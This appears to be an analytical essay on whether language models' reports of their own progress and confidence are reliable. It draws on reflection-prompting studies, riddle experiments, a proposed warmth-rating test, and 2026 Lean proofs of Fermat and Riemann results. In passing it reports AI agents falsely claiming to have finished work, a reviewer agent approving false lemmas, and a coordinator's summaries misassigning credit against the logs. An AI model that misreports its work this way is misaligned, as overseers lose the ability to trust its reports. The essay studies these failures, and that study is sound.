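$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e\,\text{acc}_B + (1-e)\,\text{acc}_A$$

where $e$ is the share of responses with explicit reflection. The term $\text{acc}_B$ is the accuracy of models told outright that the reasoning contains a mistake, and $\text{acc}_A$ is the accuracy of models that receive no trigger and don't reflect explicitly. The word by itself added almost nothing. It helped when a real reexamination followed, and in this experiment there was always a real error to find.

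### Prompting a shift when the model is uncertain

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also made models reconsider on purpose. After a first answer, they queried the model again with the sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. Accuracy rose by only half a point on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

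Reconsidering helped more when the model had been uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty as the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over each first response, and compared the 20% of responses with the highest values with the rest. On mathematics, reconsidering raised accuracy by 15.4 points in the uncertain group, from 19.7% to 35.1%, and by 5.8 points in the rest. Spontaneous shifts showed no such benefit. Even among the most uncertain mathematics traces, accuracy was 7.4 points lower in those with a shift than in those without one.

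Uncertainty may be a less useful guide than these figures suggest, because uncertain first answers were more often wrong and so left more to correct. When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty no longer predicted success on the second pass in the main data. It still did in a smaller follow-up on 500 problems, with all three prompt wordings tested.

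The benefit also depended on the model. Reconsidering raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6 points but lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4. Every version of the prompt told the model to doubt its work, so the experiment can't show whether the doubt helped or whether any request to keep working would have done the same. Comparing these prompts with a neutral one, such as "Continue working on the problem", would separate the two explanations.

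### Riddles that models solve without noticing

Cryptic crosswords were a small part of that study, and the model solved few of them. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested many more models on 201 *nazonazo*, short Japanese riddles for children. The riddles depend on puns, numbers read as words, the parts of written characters, or hidden instructions.

A traditional riddle of this type asks which *pan* you can't eat. *Pan* is Japanese for bread, so the listener thinks of stale or burnt loaves. The answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. Searching through kinds of bread doesn't lead to it. The solver has to stop treating *pan* as a food and hear it as a sound that can end a longer word, and then the answer is easy to check.

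In an online survey, 126 people each tried 20 riddles from a set of 120 and solved 52.9% on average. The researchers gave all 120 riddles to models released between 2023 and 2025, without examples or web access. Reasoning models averaged 17.6% and other models 7.6%, but GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored within the margin of error of the human average. Models have improved a lot since then, so these averages are a poor guide to how well current models can solve such riddles.

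Human scores also varied widely around the average, with clusters at 0 and at 20 out of 20. Mizumoto and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier findings on insight, but people who already knew the riddles or looked them up would produce the same cluster of perfect scores.

The traces are more relevant to self-reports than the scores are. In some traces, the model wrote down the correct answer as a candidate but kept searching and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this verification failure and counted it in four models with usable traces. The last column shows the accuracy each model would have reached if it had committed to every correct candidate.

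| Model | Correct | Correct candidate, wrong final answer | Share of wrong answers | Correct with full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 42 of 199 | 48 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 29 of 201 | 9 | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61 of 201 | 35 | 25% | 48% |
| Grok 4 | 72 of 194 | 48 | 39% | 62% |

R1 wrote the correct answer and then abandoned it more often than it gave the correct answer as its final answer. In the runs where it abandoned the correct answer, R1 would have had good reason to report optimistically on its progress when it wrote that answer, even though it was about to fail.

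The counts depend on a literal text match. Mizumoto and colleagues describe them as a lower bound, because the match misses correct ideas that are worded differently. But the counts can also be too high. R1 wrote about 52 lines per riddle, and a trace that runs through dozens of words may include the answer by accident, without the model having worked out why it fits. A useful comparison would be how often the answers to other riddles of the same type appear in the same trace.

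A model may also fail to recognize an answer because it can't check the pun. It processes text as tokens, which don't directly represent sounds or the parts of a character. A Japanese child who thinks of *furaipan* can hear that it fits, but a model without good access to the sound may find it no better than several other candidates. More careful self-monitoring would not help in that case, because the model lacks the information it needs for the check.

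In other traces, the model settled early on a wrong reinterpretation and presented it with apparent confidence. Psychologists call the human version a false insight. Mizumoto and colleagues describe this pattern but did not count how often it occurred. These two failures make it hard to judge a model's progress from the tone of its trace, because hesitant text may already contain the solution and confident text may rest on a misreading.

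### What carries over from people

Both failures have human counterparts. A few students in the think-aloud experiments wrote down the solution to a puzzle without realizing they had solved it, and people hold on to wrong solutions more firmly after an Aha experience. The similarity is only in behavior. "Aha" is a common thing to write at such a point in a solution, so its appearance in a model's trace is not evidence that anything like the human feeling accompanied it.

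People also get tired, lose interest and run out of time, any of which could lower their warmth ratings. A model doesn't tire, but it can run out of tokens or fall into a loop. *Understanding Aha Moments* found that models producing such moments were less likely to get stuck in repetition on complex problems. If that holds more widely, "wait" may sometimes help by breaking a loop, even when no new idea follows.

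The greatest difference is what the solver has read. Classic puzzles and their solutions appear in many books and web pages, and a model that has seen the frying pan riddle can recall the answer without reinterpreting anything. Mizumoto and colleagues took their riddles from a public website, but they argue that the models' low scores and failure to endorse correct answers are evidence against memorization. This is reasonable for most of the models, but the best one may still have seen some of the answers. They propose testing future models on private riddles written after each model's training cutoff.

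Even a new riddle can become more routine once the solver has learned the usual tricks. When the researchers showed four models worked examples with reasoning, all four improved, two of them significantly. Whether a problem is an insight problem or a routine one therefore has to be established for each model.

### A warmth test for models

A brief search found no study that asks a language model for repeated warmth ratings on insight and routine problems. Some experiments on agents recorded confidence after every step but did not compare the two kinds of problem. *DyCon* (2026) also comes close by estimating how a problem's difficulty changes from one reasoning step to the next. It derives the estimate from the model's hidden states and uses the length of the remaining text as a stand-in for difficulty, so it can't distinguish being close to a solution from being close to the end of the text.

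A direct test would need pairs of unpublished problems. One problem in each pair would have a misleading feature, such as a word with a second meaning, and the other would require similar work without it. The researcher would choose pairs in which the model solves both problems about equally often, perhaps between 20% and 80% of the time, so that both kinds provide successes and failures. The researcher would drop problems that the model can answer without any working, as too easy or already known.

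Eight attempts at each problem in 20 pairs would give 320 runs. At fixed intervals, say every 500 tokens, the researcher would copy the trace and ask the copy how close the work is to the correct solution, from 0 (cold) to 100 (solved). The original run would continue without the question, so giving a rating would not disturb the work as it may in the human experiments. In separate runs, the researcher could leave the ratings in the text to measure whether they change the success rate.

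The researcher would sample 16 continuations from each of the same points to estimate the true chance of success. With eight points per run, this would take about 41,000 continuations in total. The same continuations would also measure how committed the model is to the original run's answer, right or wrong.

The true chance of success would also show whether the problems are of the intended kind. It should climb in small steps on routine problems, but stay low and then jump on insight problems. Because this check doesn't use the ratings, it avoids defining insight by the feeling the experiment is supposed to study.

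Four hypotheses about what the ratings follow predict different results:

| Ratings follow | Routine problems, solved | Insight problems, solved | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of success | Gradual rise | Flat, then a jump together with the chance | Low or falling |
| The amount of text written | Gradual rise | Gradual rise before the chance changes | Gradual rise |
| Commitment to an answer | Rise as an answer takes hold | Jump when an answer takes hold | Rise toward the wrong answer |
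| A first impression of difficulty | Flat | Flat | Flat |

The first three can be compared in one equation. For run $r$ at point $k$, let $W_{rk}$ be the rating, $C_{rk}$ the chance of success and $A_{rk}$ the commitment. Then

$$W_{rk} = \alpha_r + \beta\,C_{rk} + \gamma\,A_{rk} + \delta\,k + \varepsilon_{rk}$$

where $\alpha_r$ is the general level of the ratings in that run and $\varepsilon_{rk}$ is the part that nothing else explains. Ratings that follow the chance of success give a large $\beta$, ratings that follow commitment a large $\gamma$, and ratings that follow the amount of text a large $\delta$. If all three are near zero, the ratings contain at most a first impression. The failed runs are essential here. In a successful run, the run's own answer is the correct one, so $C$ and $A$ are identical and only failures can separate them.

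The test could also settle a question that the human experiments had to leave open. When a student's warmth rating stayed flat until the solution appeared, the student may not have been getting any closer, in which case the rating was accurate, or may have been getting closer without feeling it. Researchers can't return a person to their state a minute before an insight and have them try again 16 times, but they can do this with a model. If the model's chance of success rose from 10% to 60% while its rating stayed at 20, it would have been approaching the solution without reporting it.

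## Reports made during research-level mathematics

A warmth test needs many attempts at each problem, which research mathematics rarely provides. In 2026, however, models wrote down estimates, doubts and claims during several very long runs on research problems, and the outcomes of those runs are now known.

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem left the most detailed record. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and Claude followed a later, simplified version of it. The work was difficult because a Lean proof can have no gaps, so the agents also had to write out large areas of modern number theory that nobody had yet put into Lean. They kept the statements they needed in a shared tree on the platform Prove2Me and labeled some of the unproved ones with how long they expected the proofs to take.

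### Estimates and outcomes in the Fermat run

Anthropic's timeline of the run gives both an estimate and an outcome in these cases (Day 1 was August 7, 2026):

| When | Task | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 4, night | A lemma for the modularity argument | Days | Claude found that it needed Ribet's level lowering, rated at months |
| Day 4, night | Ribet's level lowering | Months | The case the proof needed closed seven days later |
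| Day 5, morning | Rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem | 1–3 weeks | Closed about 9:40 pm that day |
| Day 5, 3:30 pm | The same | Days to about a week | Closed about six hours later |
| Day 10, noon | A step in the Langlands–Tunnell theorem | Weeks | Closed in 2 hours 16 minutes |
| Day 10, evening | A statement about power series | Medium to large | A few lines from lemmas already proved, though the proof was still in progress |
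| Day 11, 10:25 pm | First result of the independent recheck | Next morning | Next morning |
| Day 11, 10:25 pm | Building the proof as one Lean project | About a week | Done on Day 13 |

The first estimate was too short, and the recheck estimate was right. The others were too long, some of them enormously. If "weeks" means at least two weeks, the Langlands–Tunnell step took less than a hundredth of the estimated time. On shorter tasks, Lin and colleagues found that models instead mostly underestimated the remaining work.

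The success of the run explains part of this difference. The agents finished the whole proof on Day 11, so any estimate of several weeks for a necessary part was bound to be too long. If they had been stuck on Mazur's theorem for a month, "1–3 weeks" would have been too short. Earlier attempts at the project failed. According to Anthropic's announcement of the proof, the agents in those attempts had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The excerpts, most of which Claude chose, contain no estimates from those attempts, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

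The agents may also have been estimating how long the work would take a person. A language model learns how long mathematics takes mostly from texts by and about people, and dozens of agents working in parallel can finish in a day what would take one person weeks. If so, the labels could still rank the steps correctly even though the times were wrong. Comparing every label on the platform with the time the statement actually took would show whether the ranking was correct.

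But several of the errors came from misjudging what a step required, not from misjudging how fast the agents worked. On Day 4, an agent had overlooked that the lemma depended on a much deeper theorem. On Day 10, the Langlands–Tunnell step was finished quickly, mostly because a proof Claude had written the previous Friday already contained the hard part "in disguise". The statement about power series followed from existing lemmas, as a reviewer suggested. On Day 11, Claude found that it had rated another step as large because of a condition the step didn't need.

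These are small versions of the sudden solutions discussed earlier. Even when the overall argument is known, an estimate of how long one step will take depends on the method the agent currently has in mind. The work can shrink from weeks to hours if the agent finds a better method, or grow from hours to weeks if it has overlooked a dependency.

The number of proved theorems was also a poor measure of how close the agents were to finishing. They had proved about 2,100 on Day 2 and more than 10,000 on Day 6, about halfway through the run, but nobody knew then that the final proof would use 29,511. On Day 9, all sixteen steps of one part were in place but still depended on a single unproved result. Ribet's level lowering and the modularity lifting step, two of the deepest parts of the proof, were not fully proved until the same minute as the final theorem.

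### False lemmas that passed review

Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. A reviewer's approval is a form of stated confidence, and at least two approvals were found on the last day to be wrong. In one case, Claude had argued that a lemma held, but another agent then found a counterexample by computing a case that the review had not.

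The other error is simple enough to state. The lemma involved objects whose points can be added, and two maps $F$ and $G$ from one such object to another. Claude had approved the inference that if $rF = rG$ for a whole number $r$, then $F = G$. But suppose $P$ is a nonzero point with $rP = 0$, and let $G = F + P$. Then

$$rG = rF + rP = rF$$

although $F$ and $G$ are different. The inference would have been valid if the maps had respected addition, but the lemma didn't require that. Claude had marked it "true on its own" and rechecked its argument only after another agent objected. At 5:51 pm on the same day, it had caught itself making a similar mistake in a different statement.

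A false lemma could not have entered the finished proof, because Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove it, but it could have wasted a great deal of work. Agents could write proofs that relied on a lemma before anyone had proved it, so a branch of the tree could look almost complete even if the only statement left to prove was false. On Day 9, the agents found a false statement in one branch, corrected it, and closed the branch less than three hours later.

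### How the agents announced the proof

When the final theorem's status changed, several agents immediately wrote that the goal had been reached. One called it a "Historic moment (modulo re-check)", and another decided to query the platform itself before posting anything. About 25 minutes later, a person on the team asked whether the whole theorem was formalized. The agent that was to reply noted in its reasoning that it needed a precise caveat "to prevent over-claiming to colleagues".

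The caveat, described earlier, was that the platform had checked each proof separately and the independent recheck was still to come. Among other things, the recheck had to rule out circular reasoning across proofs, because two proofs that each assume the other's conclusion could both pass when checked separately.

Claude's update to the project's readers included this caveat, which made it much more careful than the software and customer-service agents' false claims that they had finished. The Fermat agents could query an external status, and a recheck was already planned. Both make it easier to report progress precisely.

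Claims about individual milestones needed qualifying too. On Day 5, an agent wrote that Mazur's theorem was "DONE on the site". Two weeks after the run, when Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with human work, it wrote that its versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others were restricted. They cover the cases needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and according to the project's documentation, none of them should be cited as a formalization of the general theorem.

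### Doubt in the Riemann run

Earlier that August, Claude had worked on an unsolved problem about the Riemann zeta function. The function is zero at infinitely many points, and these zeros are closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros except a well-understood set called the trivial zeros lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros lie on it.

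Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, it coordinated about 60 sub-agents for a day and a half while Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude raised the bound from 41.6% to 67.2% but didn't prove the hypothesis.

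Claude expressed doubt at the start of the second session. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that when Sumner told it to take a leap of faith in its capabilities, it replied, "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". Anthropic writes that Claude doubted it could make meaningful progress, and suggests that Claude may underestimate the rate of AI progress.

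Claude was right if it doubted that the run would prove the hypothesis, but wrong if it doubted that it would find anything new and worthwhile. The mathematician James Maynard called the result "a genuinely interesting mathematical contribution" in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, but he saw no way for such methods to prove the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not rule out exceptions, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of the total.

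The first session also gave Claude good reason to doubt. If each of the 650 ideas had had an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that all of them would fail would have been

$$0.99^{650} \approx 0.0015$$

or about one in 700. The ideas were surely not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, but it still points to a low chance for the next idea of the same kind. A low forecast can be accurate even when the attempt succeeds.

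The run also does not show that encouragement helped. Anthropic writes that it "seems to have helped", and mentions that a similar prompt accompanied Claude's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture. But the second session also involved much more work than the first, with 2,400 shell commands and hundreds of scripts. Separating the effect of the encouragement from that of the extra work would require runs with the same resources and neutral messages.

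### A correct result returned as "partial"

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces three and a half hours of work by one of the sub-agents, which reported on the central idea as it emerged. The export omits the model's private reasoning, and Claude wrote the explanatory notes afterwards. The coordinating Claude had asked the sub-agent to bound the number of zeros off the line by counting the negative eigenvalues of a certain matrix. After about fifty minutes, the sub-agent reported that this count was zero wherever it could be computed, so "There is nothing to fit".

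About an hour and a half later, after a long silence, it wrote out a different argument that counted positive eigenvalues. In outline, a zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair also accounts for at most one. Suppose there are $N$ zeros up to some height, of which $N_{\text{on}}$ are on the line, and let $P$ be the number of positive eigenvalues. Then

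$$P \le N_{\text{on}} + \frac{N-N_{\text{on}}}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{N_{\text{on}}}{N} \ge \frac{2P}{N} - 1$$

The primes alone give a lower bound on $P$. The predicted bound was 75% of $N$, which implies that at least half the zeros lie on the line. The sub-agent's first numerical tests gave 76.6% and 76.2%, close to the prediction.

The model then listed ways the result could be wrong and ranked "Too strong to be new" first. It returned the work to the coordinator marked "PARTIAL", presenting the bound as a claim and requesting referees. The coordinator's reaction was "my prior is that it's wrong". A follow-up run the next morning raised one half to two thirds.

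Both reports were pessimistic about an idea that proved sound, and the final result is much better supported than either suggested. Claude also produced a Lean version, and the mathematician Youness Lamzouri later found a simpler proof of the same bound, according to Live Science. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, which names Claude as its author, claims slightly more than a bound on zeros on the line, because the zeros it counts are also simple, meaning not repeated.

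The doubt and the request for referees were still reasonable, because a new argument that beats a long-standing record in one evening is usually wrong. But these reports came from a sub-agent that succeeded. Anthropic counts 30 others that tried to develop new ideas and failed. If they marked their work "partial" and asked for referees just as often, neither behavior would indicate a correct result.

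The run's logs may contain the data for a better test. Anthropic writes in its account of the session that the coordinator's briefs to its sub-agents usually included a forecast of the outcome. Comparing those forecasts with the results would show whether the coordinator could tell promising directions from dead ends. Anthropic also corrects two places where the coordinator's later summaries assigned credit in ways that didn't match the logs, so a model's recollection of a long run also needs checking.

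### The proof announced in November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and one of the two who had examined Claude's August result, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, and wrote that he had found the proof while working with Claude, which "far outpaced me near the finish line".

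The claim that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis came from Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, not from Claude or the company. Anthropic had made no public statement when International Business Times published *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and the announcement did not name the version of Claude. Alpöge said that he had steered the research toward a promising approach.

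Claude's doubt in August came in a different run, directed by someone who wasn't a mathematician, so the proof doesn't show that the doubt was mistaken. It does show how quickly a general belief about what AI models can do in mathematics may go out of date. A model learns about the abilities of AI from texts written before its training ended, which mostly describe weaker systems.

A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the formal statement and the proof were correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main public mathematics library.) In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written checker found no errors. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though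 not for every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This listing does not indicate an error, because the institute considers awarding the prize only after a solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept it.

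A readable proof will take longer than the mechanical check did. Rubinstein's draft guide was 265 pages long on November 22, but it derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove. It also relies on the Lean files for some of its inputs. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

### What a proof checker settles

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and what came before. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written several versions in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers that are formally proven, relative to set theory, never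 to accept a false proof.

If proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof, its conclusion follows from the axioms, regardless of how confident the model was. But the formal statement that was proved may differ from what its author meant. For example, someone trying to state the Riemann hypothesis might mistakenly write that every zero on the critical line has real part ½. Lean would accept a very short proof of this, because the critical line is defined as the set of points with real part ½.

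A formal statement can also be true only because its conditions never hold, which makes it uninformative. On Day 7 of the Fermat run, Claude noticed that the main condition of a statement about certain symmetries of number systems might be impossible to meet in some of the cases the statement covered.

The communities therefore checked the statement separately from the proof. They put the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Someone still has to judge whether Mathlib's wording captures what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, but experts in Lean and number theory had done this before the proof existed. This step was even easier for Fermat's Last Theorem, because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and because the final build also derived Mathlib's version from Claude's.

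A newly discovered theorem usually has no formal statement that experts have already examined. When a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, and reports the result as "verified in Lean", the reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the one described in words. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so this takes far less work than checking the proof by hand, but it includes reading any new definitions the statement depends on.

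A checker also does not measure whether people understand a proof. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that a proof that passes the computer's check will very probably satisfy him too, but that he did not understand this one yet.

### Claims by companies

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that by late September mathematicians broadly accepted the proof because its Lean code had compiled, although several found the accompanying 166-page paper almost unreadable. A few weeks later, however, Live Science wrote that mathematicians were still trying to establish whether the proof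 was correct.

A company's announcement is weak evidence about the reliability of its model's reports, even when the result is correct. The company can check the work before publishing it, while an agent's message that it has found a proof may have had no such check. OpenAI's announcement is good evidence that its agents can produce an important proof, but not that they are usually right when they say they have found a proof.

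The same effort also targeted all the other open Millennium Prize problems, a Clay Institute list that includes Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and a few further questions. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of OpenAI's 300 billion tokens, so more than half went to other attempts. If agents working on the unsolved problems also reported complete proofs, those reports would be false, and any estimate of how far such reports can be trusted would need to include them.
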